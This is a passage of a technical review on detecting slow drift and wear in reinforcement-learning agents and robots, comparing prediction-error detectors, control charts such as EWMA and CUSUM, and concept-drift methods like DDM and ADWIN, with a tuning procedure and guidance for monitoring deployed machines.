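Nasvytis and colleagues expected one-step predictions to miss noise that becomes correlated over time, and their other tests mostly supported this. When they added such noise to the observations, the dynamics model averaged an AUROC of 0.59, and DEXTER scored higher in 17 of 18 settings. The exception was Reacher with light noise correlated from one step to the next, where the dynamics model scored 0.81 and DEXTER 0.67. Two statistical change detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on Reacher because they nearly always raised an alarm at the start of the episode.

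Aljaafari and colleagues reduced DEXTER's 794 statistics to two: the average of the last ten readings and the similarity of the latest reading to the others in the window. Their detector, DEEDEE, trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. On correlated observation noise, it scored between 0.77 and 0.96 and beat DEXTER in 7 of 12 settings.

Aljaafari and colleagues describe the window average as highly responsive to slow drifts, but they have no evidence for this because every fault in their tests began at one moment and stayed. The claim is plausible, since averaging ten independent readings cuts the noise by a factor of about three, and the detector compares the result with fixed training data that cannot drift along with the fault. Their results for minor and severe faults add little, because DEEDEE's AUROC was the same for both to two decimal places in seven of ten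 comparisons. DEEDEE might therefore do well early in a gradual fault, while the fault is still small, or it might be responding to something other than size.

### Drift at sixteen speeds

Hong ran the most detailed test of drift speed so far, with four simulated walking robots, sixteen drift rates and 80 episodes per condition. A dynamics model predicts the next reading, and three kinds of detector monitor its squared error. The first smooths the error and compares it with the level before the drift, the second monitors the error's variance over 50 steps, and the third compares recent errors with a high percentile of normal errors.

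For every robot and detector, the detection rate rose from nearly 0% to nearly 100% over a narrow range of drift rates. The table shows the drift rates at which this happened for different settings of the first detector. The last column gives the drift rate multiplied by the 700 steps between onset and the end of the run.

| Robot | Critical drift per step | Error after 700 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |
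| HalfCheetah | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.2–2.8 |
| Walker2d | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.2–2.1 |
| Hopper | 0.007–0.012 | 4.9–8.4 |

Hong describes the critical rate as a boundary below which the system absorbs the drift as normal variation. The last column suggests a simpler explanation, that the system detects a drift only if the error reaches a certain size before the run ends. If so, it would detect a drift at half the critical rate in a run twice as long, and the critical rate would depend as much on the length of the test as on the detector. A test with several run lengths, or with drifts that stop at the same size, would show which explanation is right.

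For HalfCheetah, the critical rates hardly changed with a better dynamics model, even though normal squared error fell from 0.254 with the smallest of three models to 0.145 with the largest. Hong explains that the first detector measures errors relative to their normal spread, which also shrinks as the model improves. Lower normal error did not predict a lower critical rate across robots either, since Hopper had the lowest error and the highest critical rate.

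Tests on the one-legged Hopper also show that faster drift is not always easier to detect. The slowest drifts went undetected, slightly faster ones set off an alarm, and the fastest produced an unmistakable error within a few steps. In a range between those last two speeds, the robot fell within about 30 steps, before the detector had the roughly 50 steps of data it needed. Hopper fell in roughly half of its runs even with almost no drift, so the drift sped up a failure that was already common.

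No detector flagged the swinging error. Hong concludes that no detector based on prediction error could, because positive and negative deviations cancel, but squared errors are never negative and so cannot cancel. The swinging error's smaller size explains some of the result, though perhaps not all of it, because the most sensitive setting on Ant detected a linear drift that ended at only 0.07, while the largest swing reached 0.5. The figures also conflict. Detectors on Walker2d raised alarms in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no drift, so they should have raised the same false alarms under the swinging error, but Hong reports detection rates near zero there.

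CUSUM raised false alarms in more than 95% of runs that had no drift, whereas the lander's dynamics model failed by raising no alarm. Hong concludes that such methods are fundamentally unsuited to prediction errors, because the errors are unstable even in normal operation. That seems too strong, because a CUSUM's threshold can take this instability into account. Nasvytis and colleagues, who also ran a CUSUM on prediction errors, set the threshold from the totals it reached in held-out normal episodes.

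### Recent tests with only sudden changes

Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, mentions wear as a motive but tests sudden changes, simulating motor wear by halving the motors' strength in a single step. Yang's detector runs a CUSUM on the prediction error of an agent that is still learning, and compares each value with a rolling average so that the agent's progress does not trigger it. In three runs where gravity suddenly doubled, the detector fired 200 to 1,000 frames after the change and raised no false alarms beforehand.

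The rolling average would hide slow wear just as it hides learning. It covers 100 values, taken once every 100 frames, and the CUSUM subtracts half a standard deviation from each deviation before adding it to a running total. Without noise, that total would stay at zero if the error rose by less than about one standard deviation per 11,000 frames. Yang designed the detector to ignore slow change and leaves tests of gradual drift to future work.

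In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) set out to handle changes that are "small, potentially gradual". Their system compares prediction errors with a rolling average and starts retraining the agent when an error is more than three standard deviations from that average. The changes they tested were abrupt: a joint with half its gear ratio, a robot dog with one slow leg, and a model car moved from a simulator to a real track. An earlier study, *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025), also changed the simulation abruptly, after 500 normal steps.

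One of Domberg and Schildbach's tests is still relevant to slow wear. They put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip, and the car's reward fell by about 20%. The prediction error averaged over all sensors barely changed, even though the error for the car's rate of turning had a clear peak. Their system still started retraining because it also monitors the reward. A detector that used only the averaged prediction error could have missed the loss of grip.

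## Choosing and tuning a detector that also catches slow change

Factory engineers and researchers who study data streams have compared sudden and gradual changes far more often than researchers who test trained agents have. Their results favour running a few simple detectors with different memory lengths side by side, rather than looking for one best detector.

### Control charts for steps and ramps

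An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart smooths the anomaly scores and raises an alarm when the smoothed value gets too high:

z(t) = (1 − λ)·z(t − 1) + λ·x(t)

Here x(t) is the score minus its normal mean, and λ sets how quickly old scores lose weight. About half the weight falls on the latest three scores at λ = 0.2 and on the latest 69 at λ = 0.01. If the scores are independent with standard deviation s, the smoothed value settles to a standard deviation of s·√(λ/(2 − λ)), which is 0.33s at λ = 0.2 and 0.07s at λ = 0.01. A small λ therefore allows a much lower threshold, but the smoothed value takes longer to reach it.

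*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance* (2025) gives average detection delays for an EWMA-type chart that monitors the mean and the spread together. Every version raised a false alarm about once in 500 steps. The mean rose by the amount shown, in units of the original standard deviation, while the standard deviation fell to 0.9.

| Shift in mean | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
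|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75.9 | 79.6 | 106.7 | 160.8 |
| 0.5 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 33.7 | 46.8 |
| 1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

These shifts were constant, but the small ones resemble the early part of a ramp. Over this range, λ = 0.05 is a reasonable compromise because it was never more than about 20% slower than the best version.

More elaborate charts often add little. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) examines a chart that combines an EWMA with a CUSUM. For any design of this chart, a plain CUSUM has nearly the same delay if the change is present from the start and a shorter delay if it comes later. *The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts* (2021) finds that an ordinary EWMA with λ = 0.152 outperforms every version of the more complicated GWMA chart that it considers.

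A likelihood-ratio chart avoids having to choose a size or a slope in advance. The version for ramps tries every possible onset τ, fits the best slope from there, and measures how much better the ramp explains the scores than no change does:

G(t) = max over τ of (Σ u·x)² / (2s²·Σ u²)

The sums run over the steps since τ, u counts those steps, and the fitted slope is Σ u·x / Σ u². The chart ignores negative slopes and raises an alarm when G passes a threshold. *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, a dissertation, notes that the chart also estimates the onset and the drift rate when it raises an alarm, and that the user sets only the threshold. On truly linear drifts, this chart detected them faster than the likelihood-ratio chart for constant shifts over a wide range of rates.

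The difference between those two charts is probably modest. Ignoring noise, a ramp fitted to a step change captures 8/9 of the available evidence, if the fit can start the ramp somewhat before the true onset. A constant shift fitted to a ramp also captures 8/9, if it uses only the latest two-thirds of the ramp. With equal thresholds, fitting the wrong shape would lengthen the delay by about 12% on a step change and 4% on a ramp. A memory of the wrong length can add far more delay.

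The 2009 study that is the source of the CUSUM delays in Knoth's documentation compared five charts on linear drifts. When false alarms were very rare, the likelihood-ratio chart for ramps performed best overall. At practical false-alarm rates, an EWMA that uses many values of λ at once also gave balanced protection against drifts of different sizes.

### When it helps to know the expected profile

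If engineers know how a fault usually develops, they can build that profile into the detector. Han and Tsung studied such a chart, called Cuscore. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of δ adds x − δ/2 at each step, while Cuscore adds r·(x − δr/2), where r is the expected profile at that step. Suppose the profile settles at R and the actual change settles at μ. Cuscore then gains R(μ − δR/2) per step on average and CUSUM gains μ − δ/2. When false alarms are very rare, both need about the same total, so they are equally fast at

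μ = δ(R + 1)/2

This is halfway between δ, the size CUSUM is tuned for, and δR, the final size Cuscore is tuned for. Whichever chart is tuned for a size closer to the real final size is faster.

Han and Tsung simulated the matched chart and a CUSUM tuned to 1, with a false alarm about every 870 steps. For a change that started at 1 and settled at 1.25, the matched chart took 7.63 steps to detect it and the CUSUM took 7.84. For a change of the same shape but a quarter of the size, the matched chart took 113 steps and the CUSUM took 94.2. Matching the profile therefore reduced detection time by 3% when the assumed size was right, but increased it by 20% when the size was wrong.

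Cuscore's gain over CUSUM was much larger for a change that started at 1 and faded to 0.25, a pattern that a sensor shift can produce in one-step prediction errors. Cuscore detected the change in 68.9 steps and CUSUM in 128. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.25 might have done about as well as Cuscore, because Cuscore becomes the same chart once the change has settled at 0.25.

The theorem covers only changes that level off, and its result holds in a limit where the alarm comes long after the change has ended. It therefore can't show whether knowing the shape of a long ramp helps to catch it early. An agent's policy may also distort that shape, so using a range of memory lengths is safer than assuming one shape.

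### How DDM, EDDM and ADWIN work

Data-stream researchers usually monitor a classifier, a program that sorts incoming records into categories. When the relation between the records and their correct categories changes (concept drift), the classifier makes more mistakes. Most detectors are designed to detect that increase.

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the error rate p over the t predictions since the last reset, along with its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/t). It stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3·s_min. Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues (2026) note in *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* that DDM can struggle with very slow drift.

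One reason is that a long history dilutes recent errors. Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 20%. Ignoring noise, DDM needs about 240 more predictions to signal drift if the change comes after 1,000 predictions, and about 640 more if it comes after 10,000. RDDM, a later version of DDM, discards old predictions. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) reports that RDDM detects more drifts than DDM, and sooner, especially gradual ones.

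The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) measures the number of predictions between successive errors, which shrinks as errors become more frequent. It takes the mean of this number plus two standard deviations and signals drift when the result drops below 90% of its highest value so far. Its designers meant it for gradual change, but a chance stretch with few errors can raise that maximum and make an ordinary return to the average look like drift.

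ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent errors and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. It signals drift if the two error rates differ by more than

ε = √(ln(4n/α) / (2m))

where n is the length of the window, α controls false alarms, and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ for parts of length n₀ and n₁. With α = 0.002 and two parts of 500 predictions, the error rates have to differ by 17 percentage points. With two parts of 5,000, about 6 points are enough. The window grows while nothing changes, which helps with slow drift. After an alarm ADWIN drops the older part, so data from partway through a ramp can become the new reference.

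### Results on abrupt and gradual streams

Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet (2017) tested these detectors against their own in *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams*. Their detector compares a weighted average of recent accuracy with the best average so far. The table gives average delays and, in brackets, false alarms per stream of 100,000 predictions. All the results use the same kind of classifier.

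| Detector | MIXED (abrupt) | CIRCLES (gradual) | LED (gradual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDiarmid | 39 (0.7) | 161 (0.6) | 210 (0.03) |
| ADWIN | 64 (3.5) | 223 (5.6) | 521 (465) |
| CUSUM | 88 (0.4) | 300 (0.4) | 301 (0) |
| DDM | 193 (2.4) | 704 (2.3) | 446 (0.3) |
| EDDM | 247 (20) | 938 (31) | 950 (6.3) |

Every detector was slower on the gradual streams, but the streams also pose different classification problems. Detectors had 250 predictions to catch a change on the abrupt stream and 1,000 on the others. EDDM's averages are close to those limits because it missed nearly every change, catching an average of 0.7 of three on LED. Pesaranghader and colleagues also gave their own detector a window of 25 on abrupt streams and 100 on gradual ones, an advantage it would not have when the speed of the next change is unknown.

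CUSUM raised the fewest false alarms here. ADWIN detected change faster on two of the three streams, but on LED it raised a false alarm about once in 215 predictions, so some of its detections there were probably accidental.

Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, tested transitions lasting 500 to 20,000 records. They never retrained the classifier or replaced the reference data. ADWIN detected every abrupt change in their balanced synthetic data in the right batch, with no false alarms. For detectors based on error rates, slower transitions mainly increased false alarms. At lengths of 10,000 and 20,000 records, the false-positive rate rose as high as 1.0, meaning an alarm in every normal batch.

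That result is odd, because the speed of a change shouldn't affect the batches before it. The software that generated the data may explain it, because it normally blends old and new records along an S-shaped curve with no sharp beginning. Half a transition length before the midpoint, about 12% of the records are already new. If this happened in batches labelled normal, some of the false alarms were early detections. Blending the records along a ramp with an exact starting point avoids this problem.

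Aguiar and Cano (2023) ran nine detectors on 2,760 synthetic problems in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*. EDDM was the fastest, with an average delay of 15 records, and caught 95% of the changes, but almost all its alarms were false, so its precision was 0.00%. On streams without any change, it raised 62,914 false alarms on average. ADWIN took 2,192 records and caught 34.5% of the changes, with a precision of 7.4%.

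The exact figures for DDM and EDDM should be treated with caution because Aguiar and Cano's published formula codes a correct prediction as 1 and an error as 0, the reverse of what these detectors normally expect. If the experiments used that coding, both detectors were looking for improvements in accuracy. Still, EDDM's false alarms also occurred in another study. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) looked for settings that would keep DDM and EDDM silent on unchanged streams and found none for either.

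The best comparison of abrupt and gradual change comes from *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026). They applied the same changes abruptly and gradually to seven real datasets, with 50 trials for each combination of dataset and change. When the change scrambled the order of the input features, ADWIN's recall, the share of changes it detected, fell from 0.55 in the abrupt trials to 0.10 in the gradual ones, even though the gradual trials allowed twice as long for detection. Recall fell much less for two detectors that compare recent results with older ones, from 0.93 to 0.87 for SEED and from 0.92 to 0.84 for STEPD.

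DDM's recall on the same change rose from 0.04 to 0.69, but only 4% of its alarms on the gradual version were correct. Frequent alarms are more likely to land in a longer detection period by chance, so the rise isn't evidence that DDM suits slow change.

In these trials, "gradual" means that each record comes from either the old or the new distribution, and the share of new ones grows. The equivalent for a lander would be a full-strength fault that occurs more and more often. An engine that weakens a little at each step would be an example of what data-stream researchers call incremental change. Aguiar and Cano found incremental change the hardest to detect. ADWIN caught about 21% of changes in which the data for one class moved steadily to a new place, compared with 58% when a new class appeared.

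Gradual change was also harder to detect in the newest comparison, *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026), which ran ten detectors at default settings on sixteen datasets. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN was sensitive but prone to false alarms, while DDM and Page-Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, were slower and raised fewer alarms. Results also depended on the classifier. On one gradual stream, DDM raised a false alarm every 238,456 records with one classifier and every 1,408 with another. One study's ranking is therefore a poor guide to how detectors will perform on a different measure.

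### Replacing the missing labels

Counting a classifier's mistakes requires knowing the right answer soon after each prediction. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues note that immediate labels can be expensive or impossible to get. An acting agent usually has no labels, since nobody records which action would have been correct at each step. Reward is a partial substitute if the deployed machine can measure it, but a policy may still earn normal reward while a fault grows.

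A dynamics model's prediction error is a closer equivalent and needs no labels. EWMA and CUSUM can use it directly, and so can ADWIN if the error has a known range. DDM and EDDM need each step marked as right or wrong, so the experimenter would have to count a step as wrong whenever its prediction error exceeds some cutoff. If prediction errors are normally distributed, a cutoff at the 95th percentile keeps only about 22% of the evidence about a small shift, which makes the delay in detecting a small step change about 4.5 times as long as with the full error. A cutoff at the median keeps 64%. There is little reason to discard this evidence when other detectors can use all of it.

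Some detectors need no labels because they check only whether the inputs have changed. In Oda's tests, one of these missed every change that affected only the relation between inputs and outputs. A detector that monitors only an agent's observations can miss engine faults for a similar reason.

### What several memory lengths cost

The simplest way to cover several speeds of change is to average the latest W scores and compare that average with a frozen reference, using several values of W at once. In the table, the scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1. Each window raises an alarm when its average is more than four standard deviations of that average above normal, which happens by chance on about 3 steps in 100,000. The delays do not account for noise after the change.

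| Window | Step of 3 | Step of 1 | Ramp to 1 in 200 steps | Ramp to 1 in 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| 40 | 9 | 26 | 146 | 1,285 |
| 160 | 17 | 51 | 142 | 712 |
| 640 | 34 | 102 | 201 | 636 |
| All four, sharing the false alarms | 5 | 28 | 148 | 661 |

In the last row, each window gets a quarter of the permitted false alarms, which raises its threshold from 4 to about 4.32 standard deviations. The combination is then within about 8% of the best single window on every change. Dividing the false alarms hurts detection so little because a slightly higher threshold makes chance alarms much rarer.

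The longest window is also the most sensitive to harmless variation. If the normal mean rises by 0.05, perhaps because of warmer weather, the 10-step window raises false alarms about twice as often as before, and the 640-step window about a hundred times as often. An error of 0.05 in the reference mean has the same effect, and an error of that size is typical when the reference contains only 400 independent scores.

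### A tuning procedure

1. Record clean runs that cover the harmless variation the agent will meet, such as different payloads and temperatures, and freeze the reference so that it can't absorb slow faults. The price of freezing is that any normal condition missing from the recordings can cause repeated alarms until someone approves a new reference. For a 640-step window, aim for an error in the mean of about 0.01 standard deviations, which takes roughly 10,000 independent scores and many more correlated ones.

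2. Choose a fast detector for sudden faults and at least one slow detector, with the window lengths above or with EWMA charts at λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.01. If the score is a prediction error, add predictions 10 or 20 steps ahead for sensor drift, as in Danesh and Fern's tests, and keep the one-step prediction running for sudden faults. Each extra horizon needs its own predictions and thresholds, and a window longer than an episode has to carry scores over to the next.

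3. Set a limit on false alarms for the whole combination and divide it among the detectors. If 1% of clean episodes may contain a false alarm, two detectors can have 0.5% each, because the combined chance is never more than the sum. Oda divides the limit evenly between two monitors in this way. An uneven split is sensible if sudden faults are more dangerous, but it makes the slow detector slower. When the detectors often raise false alarms together, an even division is too strict, and the experimenter can lower all the thresholds together until the combination just meets the limit on clean runs.

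4. Check that limit on clean runs that played no part in setting the thresholds. Oda reimplemented a competing monitor and calibrated it to raise no false alarms, but it still raised them on two of five new unchanged streams. Small checks prove little: Oda's own method had no false alarms in 40 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Ruling out a rate above 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 clean episodes without an alarm.

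5. Tune the remaining settings on step changes and on ramps of several lengths, always within the false-alarm limit. Without the limit, tuning can favour a detector that is nearly always in alarm. One of the detectors that Cerqueira and colleagues tuned caught almost every change, but at least 92% of its alarms were false. Don't choose the setting with the lowest average delay either, because the slowest ramp dominates that average. In the window table, the average favours 160 steps over 40, although the 160-step window takes more than three times as long as the best window on the largest sudden change. Instead, divide each delay by the best delay any setting achieved on that change, and choose the setting whose worst ratio is smallest.

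6. Test on speeds left out of the tuning. Cerqueira and colleagues tune each detector on all but one dataset and test it on the one left out, and the same method works for ramp lengths. For example, tune on step changes and on ramps of 50 and 200 steps, then test on ramps of 100 and 800 steps. The 100-step ramp checks whether the settings work between the tuned speeds. The 800-step ramp, which needs a longer run, is the harder test and closer to real wear, which is usually slower than anything that fits into a simulated episode. Report the detection rate and delay for each speed separately, since an average could hide a detector that misses every slow ramp.

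## Monitoring a deployed agent for wear and changing conditions

A ramp of 800 steps is slow for a simulated test, but a robot joint or a battery may wear over thousands of episodes. Operators of a deployed machine also have no record of when wear began, so they can't calculate the detection delay. They have no matching run without wear to compare against, and load, weather and season change the scores of even a healthy machine. They can check an alarm by inspecting the machine, but they will find missed faults only if they also inspect machines that raised no alarm, so it is worth inspecting a sample of those.

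### Adding up evidence across episodes

Suppose a sensor's error grows steadily to one standard deviation of its normal readings over 1,000 episodes. Within any one episode, the error grows by 0.001 standard deviations. A detector that takes its reference from the start of each episode can never measure a larger change than that, even in the last episode.

With a frozen reference, the average over an episode is much more informative. The average of 500 independent readings has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045, and in those units the error grows by 0.0224 per episode. At one false alarm per 10,000 episodes, the ramp delay formula gives

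(6 × 9.21/0.0224²)^(1/3) ≈ 48 episodes

By then the error is 0.048, about a twentieth of the normal spread of a single reading.

To do this, the detector has to carry evidence from one episode to the next. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector that judged each episode separately would need an episode's average to be 0.166 above normal before it raised an alarm. The drift reaches that size at episode 166, although random variation would usually trigger the alarm earlier, at around episode 87.

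Correlated readings lengthen the delay, because an average over 500 of them is less precise.

| Share of each deviation that carries over | Equivalent number of independent steps per episode | Approximate delay (episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 167 | 69 |
| 0.8 | 56 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 163 |

Episodes also differ from one another, for example in payload, and longer episodes don't average out these differences. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.2, the delay would be about 132 episodes even if the steps were independent.

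### Separating wear from weather and load

Slow changes in normal conditions are harder to deal with than random differences because they look like wear. If the machine runs ten episodes a day and the seasons move its average reading up and down by 0.58 standard deviations over a year, the seasonal change at its steepest is as fast as the sensor drift in the example. A detector sensitive enough to catch that drift within days would also raise an alarm every year as the seasons changed.

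Bittencourt and Axelsson (2014), in *Modeling and Experiment Design for Identification of Wear in a Robot Joint*, measured friction at constant speed during accelerated wear tests and found that unknown variations in temperature and load changed the friction more than wear did. One remedy is to log temperature and load and subtract their expected effect from the score. Air temperature is safer for this than motor temperature, because a worn joint may run hotter, and correcting for that heat would remove part of the evidence of wear.

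Another remedy is to repeat a standard test, with the same motion, load and warm-up each time. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a system that tests robot policies on real arms around the clock, with a 20-minute rest every six hours to let the motors cool. After more than two months of use, a repeat test of one policy gave success counts of 40, 46 and 1 out of 50, compared with 39, 48 and 4 originally. That suggests little ageing, but success counts can miss modest changes. At a success rate of about 80%, two sets of 50 trials must differ by roughly 16 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

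Success can also stay high while a joint weakens badly. In *Health-Conditioned Vision-Language-Action Models for Malfunction-Aware Robot Control* (2026), a robot policy succeeded in 97.5% of trials both when the robot was healthy and at every level of weakness in one joint. Weakness in two joints nearer the base, which carry more of the load, caused sharp drops. A standard test should therefore record motor commands and tracking errors as well as success.

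The test also has to make the agent use the part that wears, which the agent may not do on its own. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (Chen, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) shows that the policy that earns the most reward may not reveal a change fastest. In the paper's inventory example, the fastest way to detect a change in demand is to always keep the stock full, which an owner who pays for storage might not otherwise do.

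Totaro, Boukas and colleagues (2020), in *Lifelong Control of Off-grid Microgrid with Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated an off-grid system of solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator, using demand and solar records from a Bolivian village of 128 households. They class battery degradation and shifts in demand and solar output as gradual changes, and equipment failure as a sudden one. The simulated battery loses capacity and efficiency over charging cycles, so the agent's policy affects how fast the battery wears.

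From November to March, there is enough sun to fill the battery on most days, and a simple rule does about as well as a controller that plans ahead. From April to October, planning matters much more. A battery could therefore lose capacity during the sunny months with little effect on cost until April. A scheduled full discharge would measure the capacity before then.

Totaro and colleagues tested how well agents adapt, not how soon a detector raises an alarm. In their sudden test, a battery's capacity fell to zero and returned after 370 hours. An agent that kept learning a model of the system adapted quickly, while the other controllers did poorly. They attribute the agent's success partly to similar failures in its training, so the event was not entirely new to it. Their gradual test used demand and solar records from a later period and did not isolate battery wear. They also assumed that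 gradual changes are smooth enough for a single model to follow.

### When to update the reference

Scheduled updates to the reference can hide wear from the detector, just as continuous updates do. Suppose the monitoring software in the sensor example reset the reference to the current level every 30 episodes. The evidence would reach only about 2.3 before each reset, short of the 9.21 needed for an alarm. Without noise, the detector would raise no alarm while the error grew to a full standard deviation.

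It is safer to update the reference only after an event that explains why normal behaviour has changed, such as a verified repair or a retrained policy. If a repair restores a part to its original condition, the original reference should fit again, so comparing the first runs after the repair with that reference helps check the repair. If they don't match, the repair was incomplete or something else has changed.

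Retraining the agent requires new clean runs because the new policy may visit other positions and speeds. The machine may already be partly worn when those runs are recorded, so the new reference would include that wear as normal. The operator should inspect the machine first, keep the original reference, and use a standard test to compare the machine with its original condition. Otherwise, a series of small, individually acceptable updates to the reference could hide a large total change.

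Recording a new reference also takes time. The 10,000 independent scores recommended for a long window take 20 episodes to record. If 95% of each deviation carries over to the next step, the same precision takes nearly 800 episodes, and the sensor in the example would drift by almost 0.8 during the recording. Pooling runs from several new machines of the same model would shorten the recording, but differences between the machines would add error. If neither a long recording nor pooling works, the operator has to accept a less precise reference and a later alarm.

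### Corrections that hide wear

Suppose a policy normally needs 60% of an engine's maximum thrust. As the engine gradually weakens, the policy can get the same thrust only by commanding 60% divided by the fraction of the engine's strength that remains.

| Strength lost | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 60% | 67% | 75% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Thrust, as a share of the original maximum | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |

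The craft flies normally until the engine has lost 40% of its strength, and up to that point only the commands show a trend. Any further loss leaves it with too little thrust, because the policy has run out of control authority, the range of forces it can still produce. *Viability under Degraded Control Authority* (2023) describes actuator wear in these terms. The smallest reserve of thrust in each episode is worth logging as well as the average, since a gust of wind or a heavy load may take all of it.

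The best measurement of this effect comes from drones with conventional flight controllers rather than learned policies. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) analysed 247 flights of a four-propeller drone with 0%, 10% or 15% blade damage. The drone consistently lost control near 30% damage, and occasionally at 15% in demanding conditions. At 10% damage, its flight closely matched that of the undamaged drone.

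The rotor speeds did contain a warning. A system close to instability recovers more slowly from disturbances, so each measurement is more like the one before it. The researchers measured this similarity, called lag-1 autocorrelation, in a sliding window of rotor speeds. The autocorrelation from a damaged drone was higher than that from an undamaged drone with probability 0.59 at 10% damage and 0.76 at 15%.

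These probabilities are equivalent to AUROCs, so a single value is weak evidence, especially at 10% damage. If the values were independent and normally distributed, a detector allowed one false alarm per 10,000 values would need about 18 values to detect 15% damage and about 180 to detect 10%. That is another reason to carry evidence from one flight to the next. But the experiment used fixed amounts of damage, so it does not measure how long it would take to detect damage that grows in service.

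The indicator also doesn't show which part is at fault or how much more damage the drone can take. The indicator needs a reference from normal flight, and its warning may come too late if the drone is already close to instability when new. A similar drone with a more tolerant controller could hover with 55% damage, but van Beers and colleagues note that extra tolerance only raises the level of damage at which the drone becomes unstable.

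Some controllers estimate a fault and cancel its effect directly. The drone controller in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* subtracts the estimated sensor error from each measurement and adjusts its commands for the estimated actuator fault. If the estimates are accurate, the fault no longer affects the flight. The estimates are then a good gauge of wear, provided that the software logs them and someone sets a limit for them.

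### Hardware evidence from 2025 and 2026

Few published studies follow a learned controller on a real machine as its parts age. The closest is *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026), which compared a new robot arm with one of the same model after a year of use. The controllers were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The average difference between commanded and executed motion, in the study's normalised units, was 32.9% on the new arm and 35.0% on the older one.

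The arm with a year of use therefore had only a slightly larger error than the new arm, whose error was already large. The researchers tested only one arm of each age, so the increase could also be an ordinary difference between two arms. One policy succeeded in 43% of trials on both arms, and the other in 40% on the new arm and 38% on the old. These similar success rates are not strong evidence that wear is harmless, because the researchers had fine-tuned each policy on demonstrations from the arm they tested it on.

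*Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) reports a clearer effect from heat. A small physical arm lifted an object in all 20 trials when cool, in 15 of 20 when its shoulder motor was above 50 °C, and in 14 of 20 when the wrist was hot as well. Unlike wear, heating reverses when the motor rests. If a detector classified heating as wear, engineers would be sent to inspect a healthy machine.

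Other recent work has been tested only in simulation. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) gives the policy a health value for each joint. This policy did better than one trained with the same degradation but without health values. The result suggests that an accurate wear estimate would help the agent as well as the maintenance team, but on a real machine someone would first have to obtain that estimate. None of these studies measures how long a detector takes to raise an alarm as wear grows.

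### Matching the response to the speed of change

After an alarm for an abrupt change, there may be only a few steps left to prevent an accident, so an automatic stop or a switch to a simpler controller can be justified even if some alarms are false. An alarm for a gradual change usually leaves time for a person to find the cause. The response must also depend on how much control authority remains, because slow wear becomes urgent when little is left.

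| Evidence | First response |
|---|---|
| Sudden, large rise in the score | Stop safely or switch to a simpler controller |
| Slow trend, ample reserve | Schedule an inspection |
| Slow trend, shrinking reserve | Reduce speed or load and inspect soon |
| Slow trend that may be due to weather or a new task | Ask a person to review the logs and run the standard test |
| Almost no reserve, whatever the trend | Stop safely until someone has inspected the machine |

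The trend gives a rough deadline for the inspection. In the sensor example, the alarm comes at episode 48, when the error is 0.048. If the agent can tolerate an error of 0.5, about 450 episodes remain. But a slope fitted to 48 noisy averages could plausibly be anywhere from 0.00055 to 0.00145 per episode, even if the starting point is known. The number of episodes remaining could be as low as 300 or as high as 860, if the error keeps growing at a steady rate. An inspection within 100 episodes would leave a reasonable margin.

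Narrowing the operating range can delay failure. The drones with 15% damage lost control only occasionally, in demanding conditions, so keeping a damaged drone to gentle flight in still air might prevent some losses of control until it is repaired. *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of InverterBased Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes an earlier method that reduces control signals once it detects a weakened actuator, so that they don't exceed what the actuator can deliver. The operator should test any such restriction first, because some tasks become less safe with less force. For example, a lander that limits its thrust may hit the ground harder.

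Some real faults don't need a quick response. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) points out that someone still has to check whether a sensor fault matters for the particular controller and its objective. As with labels based on harm, the answer depends on the task. The weak joint that never reduced the robot's success could wait for the next scheduled service, unless a new task was about to put more load on it.

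### Adapting instead of raising an alarm

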